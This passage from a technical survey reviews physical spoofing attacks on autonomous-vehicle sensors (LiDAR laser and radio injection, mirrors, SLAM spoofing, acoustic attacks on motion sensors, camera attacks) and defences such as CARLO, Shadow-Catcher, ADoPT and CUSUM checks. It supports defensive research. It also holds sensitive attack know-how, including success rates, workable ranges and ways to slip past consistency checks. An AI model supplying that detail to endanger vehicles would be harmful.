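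Longer fingerprints would be harder to match by accident, but they would need more pulses per measurement. This could exceed the limits for eye safety or, if the total laser power stayed the same, reduce the LiDAR's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. The defence relies on attackers being unable to predict these parameters, even if they know how it works.

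### Tests on moving vehicles

A roadside attacker has to keep a laser pointed at a small sensor on an approaching car. Before 2025, no published test came close to normal driving conditions. In the PLA-LiDAR experiments, two cars drove side by side at the same speed, and someone aimed the laser by hand from up to 15 m away. The 5 km/h test of the removal attack used automatic tracking that locates the LiDAR in an ordinary camera image. Sato and colleagues found that this type of tracking worked only up to 5 m.

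Their own system instead locates the LiDAR by the infrared light it emits, and it could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 m away. High-frequency jamming succeeded in at least 96% of attempts until the car was 20 m away, which the researchers give as its braking distance at that speed. The car takes about 5.4 seconds to travel from 110 m to 20 m. The version designed for fingerprinted LiDARs succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. Synchronised injection also placed more than 1,000 points with the car moving at 60 km/h, but it still works only on older LiDARs with a predictable firing sequence.

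The researchers also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it and crashed into a mock parked car. This shows that the false signal can affect the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes, at least in the configuration they tested. The attackers knew the height of the LiDAR and tested on a straight, flat road. A bend or a hill could make aiming harder.

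### Radio waves

An attacker can also bypass the LiDAR's light sensor. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used radio waves that the LiDAR's internal wiring picks up like an antenna. They produced four effects:

- small distance errors of up to 10 cm
- the loss of some or all points
- a complete shutdown that lasted until someone restarted the LiDAR
- false points at chosen positions.

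The distance errors arise because the interference adds to the electrical signal from a real reflection and shifts its peak in time. An error of 10 cm corresponds to a shift of 0.7 ns. Stronger interference can overwhelm the receiver so that it no longer detects reflections.

Jin and colleagues suspected that interference could also make points disappear by triggering the LiDAR's fault detection. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature and voltage, and may treat its measurements as invalid if it detects a fault. To tell this apart from an overwhelmed receiver, the researchers gradually reduced the interference. At some radio frequencies the points returned gradually, as expected if the receiver had been overwhelmed, but at others they returned all at once, as expected if a fault alarm had switched off. The LiDAR's diagnostic page also supported the fault explanation, because the temperature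 reading, normally about 40 °C, jumped between −200 and 150 °C during the attack.

The shutdown probably has a similar cause. In one test, the reported rotation speed of a VLP-16 fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute before the LiDAR switched off. Radio waves also disturbed the same type of rotation sensor when the researchers tested it separately, so a false speed reading may have triggered the safety mechanism that shuts down the LiDAR to protect people and equipment.

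To inject chosen points, the researchers needed a method similar to the one for ultrasonic voice commands. The short pulses that imitate a reflection do not travel well as radio signals, so they used the pulses to vary the strength of a radio carrier. They injected more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser attack they cite.

The team tested the other three effects on five LiDARs from a distance of 30 cm. Four of the five randomise their timing and three also encode their pulses, but all five lost points. The VLP-16 and one other model lost every point, while the three with encoded pulses lost only some. Two LiDARs shut down. In a separate test, the attack hid an object from a LiDAR 5 m away and needed less precise aiming than a laser. The team also ran feasibility tests with a moving LiDAR, but these did not match the speeds or distances of the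 laser attacks on the road.

### Mirrors

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary flat mirrors to redirect a LiDAR's own pulses, which can produce false points. This falls just outside signal injection as defined here because the attacker sends no signal, but the point cloud is wrong in the same way.

To create an obstacle, the attacker angles the mirror so that a pulse bounces off it, hits a real object and returns by the same route. The LiDAR assumes that light travels in a straight line. It therefore reports a point in the direction of the mirror, at a distance of

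d = d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to the object. If the mirror is 8 m away and the object is 4 m from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a point 12 m away, behind the mirror. One of the scenarios reflects the pulses onto the side of the car itself, so that the car detects its own bodywork as an obstacle at the corner it is about to turn.

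An attacker can hide an obstacle by placing a mirror in front of it and tilting the mirror towards the sky or the ground. Pulses reflected into the sky never return, so the LiDAR records empty space.

Yahia and colleagues tested both effects outdoors with a LiDAR on the roof of a vehicle running Autoware. The false points led to incorrect detections and unsafe decisions such as emergency braking. The researchers also simulated other traffic situations in CARLA. A pulse fingerprint based on timing would not expose this attack, because the reflected light comes from the LiDAR itself and the gap between its pulses is unchanged.

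### Spoofing a vehicle's position

Many robots and self-driving cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software builds a map while tracking the vehicle's position on it. It compares each new point cloud with earlier ones and finds the movement that aligns them best. If a wall appears 1 m closer in a new scan than in the previous one, the software normally calculates that the vehicle has moved 1 m towards it.

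An attacker can distort a robot's estimate of its own movement by injecting a false wall into its LiDAR scans and moving it. The real surroundings still indicate the true movement, so earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for finding places where the alignment between scans is easy to disturb, and demonstrated an attack on a real robot during a long journey.

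*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to streets and indoor spaces with many features. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, but its points pulled the estimate in many directions, and these pulls partly cancelled out. D-SLAMSpoof injects a flat or L-shaped wall, so that most of the points pull in the same direction, and moves the wall towards and away from the LiDAR.

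The wall cannot move too fast, because SLAM software ignores matches between points that are too far apart. With a distance limit of 1 m and ten scans a second, the fastest usable speed is 10 m/s. In simulations, the position error was largest at 9.8 m/s with that limit and at 4.9 m/s with a limit of 0.5 m, which supports this explanation.

The main simulation placed the attacker at 100 positions along each of three recorded routes. An attack succeeded if it caused a position error of at least 3 m. An earlier study considered 0.29 m enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. D-SLAMSpoof succeeded in 87.2% of cases on average, compared with 22.8% for the fixed wall. In an indoor test with real lasers and a VLP-16, it succeeded almost 100% of the time against three SLAM programs. However, the 100 trials for each recording differed only in the software's random starting conditions,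 so they were not 100 separate physical attacks. Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective on LiDARs with random timing or pulse fingerprints.

They also tested a defence that compares two independent estimates of the vehicle's movement. One comes from SLAM and the other from sensors that a laser cannot affect, such as accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel rotation counters. The defence calculates

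D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂

where E₁ measures the disagreement in direction, E₂ measures the disagreement in speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle stops using SLAM and relies on its motion sensors until the attack ends. This is a cross-modal consistency check, and D is a combined residual.

On two simulated routes that the researchers had not used to tune the check, it had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, and it prevented the sudden large position errors. The researchers did not test the defence in their real experiment, and they acknowledge that the weights are difficult to choose if the route is unknown. The defence also depends on correct readings from the motion sensors, and sound can make those readings wrong.

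### Resonance and aliasing in motion sensors

The suspended mass in an accelerometer behaves like a weight on a spring. It has a resonant frequency at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement, much as someone can push a child on a swing higher by pushing in time. If F is the strength of the push and m is the mass, a push at frequency ω (in radians per second) moves the mass back and forth with amplitude

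A = (F/m) / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (ω₀ω/Q)²)

where ω₀ is the resonant frequency and Q describes how little energy the system loses in each cycle. At resonance, the amplitude is Q times the displacement that a constant force of the same strength would cause. If Q is 100, sound at the resonant frequency moves the mass 100 times as far.

Gyroscopes have a similar weakness. Sound that pushes the vibrating mass sideways, as rotation would, produces a false reading even when the device is still.

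These vibrations usually have frequencies of thousands of hertz, far above those of a vehicle's movements. A filter ahead of the converter should remove them. If it lets some through, aliasing can turn them into slow changes that look like real motion.

Suppose the converter takes 1,000 samples a second and the mass vibrates at 8,003 Hz. The mass completes 8.003 cycles between samples. The converter cannot register the eight complete cycles, so each sample catches the vibration just 0.003 of a cycle further along. After about 333 samples, or a third of a second, the samples have traced one full cycle. The data show a vibration of

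|8,003 − 8 × 1,000| = 3 Hz

A software filter cannot remove the aliased 3 Hz signal without also removing real movements at that frequency. Aliasing matters for drones because their flight controllers withstand most rapid oscillations but can correct for a slow one as if the drone had tilted.

At exactly 8,000 Hz, every sample is taken at the same point in the vibration's cycle, so the reading is constant. A gyroscope could then report a steady rotation of, say, 1 degree per second. Navigation software that simply added up this reading would have a heading error of 60 degrees after one minute.

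A constant false reading is hard to maintain because it depends on the sensor's clock. If the clock runs 0.01% fast, the converter takes 1,000.1 samples a second instead of 1,000, and an 8,000 Hz vibration appears at 0.8 Hz instead of 0 Hz. The false rotation then reverses direction about every 0.6 seconds, and most of the heading error cancels out. An attacker who wants a lasting error has to adjust the sound as the clock drifts.

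Sampling a motion sensor at irregular intervals makes it much harder for an attacker to fake steady motion with vibrations. Each sample falls at an unpredictable point in the vibration, so the false signal resembles random noise. As with timing randomisation in LiDAR, the sensor still responds to the attacker's signal, but the attacker can no longer control the reading precisely.

### Cameras

Some cameras use a gyroscope for image stabilisation. When it detects shaking, a small motor shifts the lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency can make the motor compensate for movement that never happened, which blurs the image.

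For example, suppose a false signal makes the gyroscope in a camera's image stabiliser report a rotation of 10 degrees per second, and the camera takes 20 ms to capture an image. The stabiliser could then shift the view by 0.2 degrees during the capture. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees, so the blur is around six pixels long. A nearby car would still be recognisable, but a distant pedestrian only 20 pixels wide might not be. The image sensor works correctly throughout, because the false signal enters through the gyroscope.

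Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row, so the bottom of the image shows a slightly later moment than the top. A lamp that flickers rapidly lights some rows and leaves others dark, which creates stripes. People see only a steady glow if the flicker is fast enough.

If a camera takes 20 ms to read 1,000 rows, it starts a new row every 20 microseconds. A 2 ms flash then appears as a stripe about 100 rows high, if each row collects light only briefly. With a longer exposure, the stripes fade because each row averages over more of the flicker. An attacker who controls the timing and colour of the flashes could place a coloured band across a traffic light or road sign. The attacker has to match the camera's timing closely, or the band will drift up or down from one image to the next.

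The silicon in a camera's image sensor responds to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter normally blocks most of this light, but some cameras have a weak filter or none, often to improve night vision. In the images from these cameras, an infrared lamp can appear as a bright spot. A detector might classify an infrared lamp beside a traffic light as another lit signal, while people at the scene notice nothing.

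How well an infrared attack on a camera works depends on the camera's filter. If the filter lets through 1% of the infrared light, the attacker needs a source 100 times as strong as for an unfiltered camera. Better filters therefore protect against infrared attacks, but not against the rolling-shutter attack, which uses visible light that the camera has to record.

A distorted image does not necessarily lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, because the vehicle may track objects over several images or receive correct data from other sensors. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu et al., 2022) lists several camera-spoofing attacks as possibilities that still need validation. For LiDAR, the Autoware crash provides direct evidence that false sensor data can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

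## Physical constraints that learned detectors ignore

A physical constraint is a relation that any real scene must satisfy. For example, a solid object blocks laser beams, so a LiDAR cannot record the road through a parked car. The laws of motion also limit how sharply a drone can turn. A statistical regularity, by contrast, usually holds but has exceptions. Pedestrians mostly appear at the side of the road, but one can stand in the middle of it.

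Some patterns in recorded driving scenes are physical constraints, which have no exceptions, and others are regularities that usually hold. The data doesn't show which are which, so a detector trained on these scenes may learn a regularity and miss a constraint.

### Sixty points instead of two thousand

Adv-LiDAR made Apollo detect a car from about 60 false points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues point out that a real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points in KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings made with a 64-laser LiDAR. The fake car was also narrower, at 8 degrees wide compared with about 15 degrees for a real one.

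Some real cars return few points too, because another vehicle hides most of the car or because the car is far away. The beams spread out as they travel, so the number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 2,040 points on KITTI cars 5 to 10 m away and 117 on cars 25 to 30 m away.

Sun and colleagues describe two constraints that separate these cars from a sparse fake nearby:

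- *Inter-occlusion* is the blocking of one object by another. If the LiDAR records only part of a nearby car, something must stand in front of the rest.
- *Intra-occlusion* is the blocking of an object by its own surface. The near side of a car stops beams from reaching its interior or the road behind it. If a nearby car returns only a few scattered points, most beams must have passed through it, which is impossible.

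The researchers tested whether three detectors of different designs respect these constraints. Apollo 5.0 works on a top-down view of the point cloud, PointPillars divides it into vertical columns, and PointRCNN processes the individual points. In 100 KITTI scenes, the researchers cut out the points of a partly hidden car and moved them to 5 to 8 m in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. All three detectors still found a car every time, and 99.5% of the confidence scores changed by less than 10%.

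Cars more than 30 m away gave the same result. After the move, all three detectors found every one of them, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 7.5%. In one example, 38 points were enough to fool all three detectors.

### An attack without knowledge of the detector

An attacker can exploit this weakness by copying the points of a partly hidden car and injecting them close to the target. Adv-LiDAR required full knowledge of the detector, and when Sun and colleagues tested 20 of its point sets that fooled Apollo 5.0, none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

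For their own attack, they collected 100 point sets from partly hidden cars in KITTI and generated another 100 by simulating laser beams on a 3D model of a car. No set had more than 200 points, the most their laser could reliably inject. They added these sets to about 15,000 KITTI point clouds and counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a vehicle at the target position. The mean success rate was about 80%. With more than 60 points, the success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors.

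These were digital tests. Only two of the point sets came from a real laser and LiDAR in a laboratory, and the recorded points were then inserted into KITTI scenes. The success rates were 75% on PointRCNN, 88% on Apollo and 98% on PointPillars.

### Why the detectors ignore occlusion

One likely reason detectors ignore occlusion is that training does not penalise them for it. Training adjusts the network until its boxes match the ones that people have drawn around real objects. Every recorded scene obeys the physical constraints, so a car 5 m away with nothing in front of it never appears as only a few points. A detector that checked for an obstacle in front of the car would therefore score no better on these scenes than one that did not. The scenes also contain many distant and partly hidden cars, and training penalises the detector for missing them. It therefore learns that a few points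 can be a car, but not that the car must be distant or partly hidden.

This explanation is an inference, because the experiments show that three detectors accept impossible cars but not why. Sun and colleagues emphasise the detectors' architecture. These neural networks mainly combine information from neighbouring positions, but a hidden car may be several metres from the vehicle that hides it. Designers also want a detector to recognise a car wherever it stands. PointRCNN, for instance, measures positions from the centre of each candidate box, which leaves out the distance to the LiDAR.

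A retraining experiment suggests that the architecture matters. The researchers added two 60-point fakes to every training scene so that the detectors could learn to reject them. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, and accuracy on hard-to-see real cars dropped by more than 10%. Retraining should have worked much better if a lack of counterexamples were the only problem.

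Evidence on newer detectors is limited. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) measured which parts of a car contribute most to its detection by PointPillars and SECOND, another widely used detector. Most of the important points were at the car's edges and corners. In one test, disturbing the 30 most important one-degree slices of the view hid every car, while randomly chosen slices required 50. The detectors therefore rely heavily on a small part of each object, which fits the earlier findings. However, the study did not test occlusion, and the two detectors date from 2018 and 2019.

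### CARLO: looking for beams that passed through

CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues, checks each car after the detector has found it, so it works with existing detectors without retraining. It uses the fact that a LiDAR point shows both that there is a surface at that point and that the straight path from the LiDAR to it is empty.

CARLO divides the car's bounding box into cubic cells with 25 cm sides. It marks a cell as free if a beam crossed it on the way to a point farther away, and calculates

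f = (free cells in the box) / (all cells in the box)

A box 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high contains 16 × 8 × 6 = 768 cells, each 0.25 m on a side. A real car stops most beams at its near surface, so few of the cells are free. With a sparse fake, most beams pass between the false points and hit the road behind, leaving many cells free. In a comparison of real KITTI cars with 600 simulated fakes, the two ranges of f, the fraction of cells that are free, did not overlap, even with an allowance for errors in the detector's boxes.

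Calculating f takes about 100 ms per car, which is too slow for a busy road. CARLO therefore starts with a faster test on the viewing cone, or frustum, which is the region of space that lies in the same directions as the box when seen from the LiDAR. It calculates

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the viewing cone)

Suppose the cone contains 500 points. If 60 belong to a fake car and 400 lie behind it, g is 0.8. If 450 belong to a real car and 20 lie behind it, g is 0.04. This test takes about 5 ms but is less reliable, because reflections from the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart when the box is slightly wrong. CARLO uses g to decide the clear cases and calculates f for the rest, which brings the average time to 8.5 ms per car.

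CARLO reduced the mean attack success rate to 5.5%. With 200 injected points, the rate fell from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. At least 99.5% of CARLO's alarms were correct, and the false alarms were for real cars at least 40 m away. This percentage would be lower in ordinary driving, though, because every test scene contained a fake car.

### SVF: building occlusion into the detector

Sun and colleagues also designed a detector that takes occlusion into account, called sequential view fusion (SVF). It uses the range view, an image of the scene from the LiDAR's own position in which each pixel corresponds to one beam direction. A point (x, y, z) falls in

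column = arctan(y/x) / Δθ and row = arctan(z/√(x² + y²)) / Δφ

rounded to whole numbers, where Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between beams. A hidden car and the van in front of it may be far apart in a top-down view, but they are next to each other in the range view. The points of a sparse fake are scattered among points from the road behind it.

Adding the range view did not by itself stop the attack. The researchers rebuilt MV3D and MVF, two earlier designs that combine the range view with other views, and the attack worked as well on them as on the original PointPillars. The networks received the occlusion information but relied mainly on the other views.

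SVF makes the range view harder to ignore by working in three steps:

1. A separate network examines only the range view and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle.
2. The system attaches this probability to the corresponding point in the 3D point cloud.
3. An ordinary detector, such as PointPillars, finds objects in the expanded point cloud.

The mean attack success rate fell to 2.3%, but accuracy on real cars also fell slightly. For cars of moderate difficulty, the average precision of PointPillars dropped from 76.9% to 74.1%.

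Sun and colleagues trained SVF on KITTI scenes without any fakes, yet it resisted them. This shows that a detector can learn to reject impossible cars without seeing examples of them, so the training data cannot fully explain the weakness.

The researchers also tried adaptive attacks on both defences. Against CARLO, they moved the false points to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less free space. Against SVF, they tried to raise the vehicle probabilities from the range view. Neither attack worked, and the average vehicle probability for the false points stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. But these attacks could only move or rotate the points as a group, so an attacker who chose each point's position separately might do better.

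### Shadow-Catcher: checking the space behind an object

CARLO works poorly on pedestrians. Hau and colleagues took 60 real pedestrians from KITTI and reduced each to 60 points to imitate a fake. For most of them, CARLO's measure of free space, f, was zero both before and after the reduction, because a pedestrian's box is too small to contain much measurable free space. Pedestrians are also easier to fake than cars, because they average about 200 points in KITTI, which is as many as an attacker could inject in 2020.

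Shadow-Catcher instead looks for the empty region that every solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. In 120 KITTI scenes, Hau and colleagues found such a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. The system draws lines from the LiDAR past the corners of the detected box to find the sides of the shadow. For an object lower than the LiDAR, the length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

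l = dh / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the LiDAR's height. If the LiDAR is 2 m above the ground, a car 1.5 m high whose far side is 8 m away casts a shadow 24 m long.

Real shadows often contain a few stray points, for example from a tall object farther back. Shadow-Catcher therefore examines only the lowest 20 cm above the ground and gives each point a weight of

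w = 2^(−s/α)

where s runs from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, and α controls how quickly the weight falls. It calculates a similar weight from the point's distance to the centre line and multiplies the two. The average over all the points, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the anomaly score. A score above 0.2 indicates an attack.

In 600 scenes with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 m ahead, Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the fakes and 6.9% of the real objects. The KITTI scenes that the researchers labelled contained about five objects each. If errors were independent, roughly 30% of such scenes would include at least one false alarm at this stage.

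Attackers could also exploit a shadow check by injecting points behind a real pedestrian so that the car dismisses the pedestrian as fake. A single point can be enough to trigger the check, because the score is an average and the shadow may otherwise be empty. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage that counts the clusters of points in a suspicious shadow and measures their density. The road behind a fake object produces many clusters, while a few injected points produce hardly any.

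Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew exactly how this stage worked would need at least 200 points to make an empty shadow look like a fake object's shadow. About 14% of real shadows already contained clusters, so those shadows might require fewer points.

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check only objects that the detector has found, so they cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) instead searches for shadows that do not belong to any detected object.

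### Checking motion over time

A real car does not suddenly appear in the middle of an empty road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this constraint in a system called 3D-TC2. A neural network uses the previous 20 point clouds to predict what should now occupy each cell of a top-down map. The system then places the detector's current boxes on the map and raises an alarm if the detector reports a car where most cells in the box should contain background.

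You et al. tested 3D-TC2 on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings made with a 32-laser LiDAR. It caught more than 98% of the fake cars that had fooled the detector, but only 47% to 57% of the fake pedestrians. The prediction network was the main weakness, since it classified only about 77% of real pedestrians correctly.

ADoPT avoids this dependence on recognising objects. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points directly:

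1. The system estimates how each point has moved between recent point clouds. A penalty discourages neighbouring points from moving in different directions, so that a fake object distorts the estimate less.
2. It uses these movements to shift ten earlier point clouds to where their points should be now.
3. It combines them with the new point cloud and groups nearby points into clusters.
4. It discards every cluster that contains an older point. The clusters that remain have no history, and enough of them trigger an alarm.

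Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and CARLO on nuScenes, using fakes of up to 200 points:

| Check | False alarms | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

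CARLO did no better than chance, far worse than in its original results. Part of the difference may come from how Cho and colleagues counted false alarms. They counted a whole point cloud as a false alarm if even one object in it was wrongly flagged. If a check wrongly flags 2% of objects and each scene contains 30 objects, it raises a false alarm in about 45% of scenes. The LiDAR was also different, and real objects return fewer points with 32 lasers than with 64.

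ADoPT's reported figures are probably optimistic, because Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for dense and sparse fakes, and on the road the type of fake would not be known in advance. For sparse fakes of up to 64 points, the detection rate was 85.4% with 9.3% false alarms. ADoPT also takes 2.1 seconds to reach a decision, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 m. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but is less accurate.

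A more basic problem for both systems is that an attacker can keep injecting a fake, whereas the tests inserted each one into a single point cloud. 3D-TC2 bases its prediction on 20 point clouds, which span about one second in the recordings used, so a fake that persisted for a second would appear in all of them. You et al. left such attacks to future work. Cho et al. suggest deleting the false points as soon as ADoPT detects them, so that the fake never builds up a history, but they did not test this.

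Real objects can also appear suddenly in LiDAR data. When a child runs out from behind a van, the earlier point clouds do not contain the child. The child existed all along and broke no physical constraint, but the check can use only what was visible.

### PercepGuard: movement that fits the class

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to cameras. Its system, PercepGuard, targets attacks that make a detector misclassify objects. For example, an attacker might display a pattern on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind identifies it as a person and brakes on a motorway.

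A camera system tracks each object with a sequence of boxes, each with a position, a height and a width. A person's box is usually tall and narrow, while a car's is wide. PercepGuard uses a neural network to predict the object's class from the sequence of boxes alone, and raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's.

An attacker can imitate this statistical regularity. PercepGuard caught 99% of ordinary attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. When Man and colleagues optimised the displayed pattern to change the shape of the boxes as well as the class, the detection rate fell to 85.6%.

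Giving PercepGuard the speed of its own vehicle and the relative speed of the object brought its detection rate back to 99% in simulation. If a vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and the "person" ahead stays at the same distance, the person must also be moving at 100 km/h. No one can run that fast, so speed adds something close to a physical constraint. In real-world tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

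Other researchers have obtained weaker results:

- *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 attack sequences. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 out of 1.
- *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted the boxes slightly without changing the object's class. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes, though its designers did not intend it for this kind of attack.
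- *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked cameras that follow a moving target. PercepGuard usually caught the basic attack but detected one variant only 2.8% of the time, which is less than the false-alarm rate in its original driving tests.

PercepGuard compares an object's class with its track, so an attacker who controls both can make them agree. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) later developed *VOGUES*, a defence that also covers attacks on tracking. They report that an adaptive attack on it requires disturbances 30 times as strong as those in earlier tracking attacks.

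### When the attacker has enough points

Sun and colleagues say that attackers would find the constraints behind CARLO very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to satisfy. This claim was reasonable for attackers limited to 200 points, but the geometry of LiDAR allows a better-equipped attacker to satisfy the constraints.

When a LiDAR keeps only the strongest return from each pulse, each successful false point replaces a real one. The beams that would hit a real car are those that would otherwise reach the road in its shadow. If an attacker injects a false point into all of them, the fake car has the right density, no beam passes through it, and the space behind it contains no points. CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher would then find no violation.

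Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, estimating that about 1,500 well-placed points would make a fake car indistinguishable from a real one. Hau and colleagues also acknowledge it, writing that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's density. They therefore claim protection only within 10 m. Between 10 and 15 m, a real pedestrian returns about 207 points on average, so few that an attacker could already imitate one with 2020 equipment.

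Later attacks injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16. That model has a quarter as many lasers as the LiDAR used for KITTI, so a nearby car might return roughly 500 points instead of 2,000. An attacker would then have at least 12 times as many points as needed to imitate the car. The original tests of CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher used at most 200 injected points, so their low attack success rates are weak evidence of how these defences would perform against attacks on this scale.

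An attacker also has to put the injected points in the right places, which timing randomisation makes difficult on newer LiDARs. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think it is still difficult to fake an object within 5 m of a modern LiDAR with a robust detector. Much of the protection on such a LiDAR comes from the sensor's design.

A convincing fake must also change as the vehicle approaches. A real car's point count grows roughly 17-fold as the distance falls from about 27 m to 8 m, and an attacker would have to add points at the same rate while keeping the shape correct. The attacker could instead use real objects, as the frustum attack does when it gets past defences of this kind by placing false points in line with a real car. But even a fake that satisfies every constraint on the point cloud exists only in the LiDAR data, and a camera facing the same way would still show an empty road.

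## What a consistency check tests, and the argument for it

If a LiDAR reports a car where a camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. A system can notice this only if it compares them. A consistency check does so in four steps:

1. It predicts what a reading should be.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, which gives the residual.
3. It compares the size of the residual with a threshold.
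4. It raises an alarm if the residual is larger.

The prediction can come from another sensor, from earlier readings of the same sensor or from a model of how the vehicle moves.

### Testing a single residual

Suppose a LiDAR and a radar measure the distance to a car 20 m ahead. The standard deviation of the error is 0.1 m for the LiDAR and 0.3 m for the radar. The check uses the radar reading as its prediction, so the residual r is the LiDAR distance minus the radar distance.

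Even without an attack, the two readings rarely match exactly. If their errors are independent, the variances add up, and the residual has a standard deviation of

σᵣ = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32 m

The *normalised residual test* measures the residual in units of this standard deviation:

z = |r| / σᵣ

The check raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold, for example 3. If an attacker shifts the LiDAR reading by 3 m, so that the car appears to be 23 m away, z is about 9.5 and the check detects the attack. A shift of 0.6 m gives a z of 1.9, so the check misses it. A better LiDAR would hardly help, because most of σᵣ comes from the radar.

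These values of z leave out the random error in each reading. With that error included, a 0.6 m shift would exceed the threshold in about one comparison in seven. If the errors are normally distributed, 0.27% of comparisons would also exceed it without any attack, which is about 97 false alarms an hour at ten comparisons a second. A threshold of 5 would reduce this to about one false alarm every two days, but the 0.6 m shift would then take about 100 seconds to trigger an alarm. The test is therefore best at catching large errors, including brief ones.

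For several quantities at once, such as position and speed, the equivalent score is rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. The matrix describes how large the normal errors are and how they vary together.

### Adding up small residuals

A small error that persists is easier to detect over many readings. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S for this purpose:

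S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

At each step k, the score S rises by the size of the residual and falls by a fixed allowance b, but never drops below zero. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Because b is larger than the average residual size in normal operation, S keeps returning to zero unless the residuals stay unusually large.

In the LiDAR and radar example, the check can use z as the residual. Without an attack, z averages about 0.8. With b = 1.5 and τ = 6, the 0.6 m shift adds about 0.4 to the score at each comparison and triggers an alarm after about 14 comparisons, or 1.4 seconds. The single-reading test with a threshold of 5 took 100 seconds to detect the same shift. If successive errors are independent, CUSUM raises no more false alarms than that test.

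CUSUM can miss a brief error that the single-reading test would catch. A false shift of 2 m in one reading gives a z of about 6.3, which exceeds 5 but raises S by only 4.8. A system can run both tests, but neither catches an attacker precise enough to keep z from ever exceeding 1.5.

A persistent error triggers CUSUM even when nobody is attacking. A badly mounted radar that always reads 0.6 m short raises the score just as an attack would.

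### Where the prediction comes from

Consistency checks fall into four broad kinds, depending on the source of the prediction:

| Kind of check | Source of the prediction | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Earlier readings from the same channel | A car appears on a stretch of road that was empty a moment ago |
| Physical-model | The laws of physics, often combined with the vehicle's own commands | A drone's gyroscope reports a fast turn that its motors could not have caused |
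| Semantic | What is normal for a class of object or a type of scene | A "person" keeps pace with motorway traffic |
| Cross-modal | A channel of a different modality | The LiDAR places a car at 23 m and the radar places it at 20 m |

These kinds of check overlap. Occlusion checks such as CARLO test a physical constraint within a single point cloud, and PercepGuard combines an object's class with its movement over time.

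Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that such checks can work because many attackers lack precision (they cannot produce exactly the error they want) or continuity (they cannot sustain it from one reading to the next). Either weakness can make a false object jump, flicker or fail to fit its surroundings.

A patient attacker can exploit a temporal check, because the check uses past readings, including false ones, to predict the next. Suppose the attacker moves a false object by 10 cm per reading, at ten readings a second. Each reading is close to the one before, but after ten seconds the object has moved 10 m. Attackers who spoof satellite positioning use a similar method, called a carry-off attack. They gradually overpower the real signal, then lead the receiver away from its true position.

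An attack on the LiDAR does not change the radar reading, so a cross-modal check limits the total error as well as the error per step. The vehicle needs a second suitable sensor for this check. Akowuah and Kong therefore classify checks by how much knowledge of the vehicle's physics they require and whether they need redundant sensors.

### Control invariants

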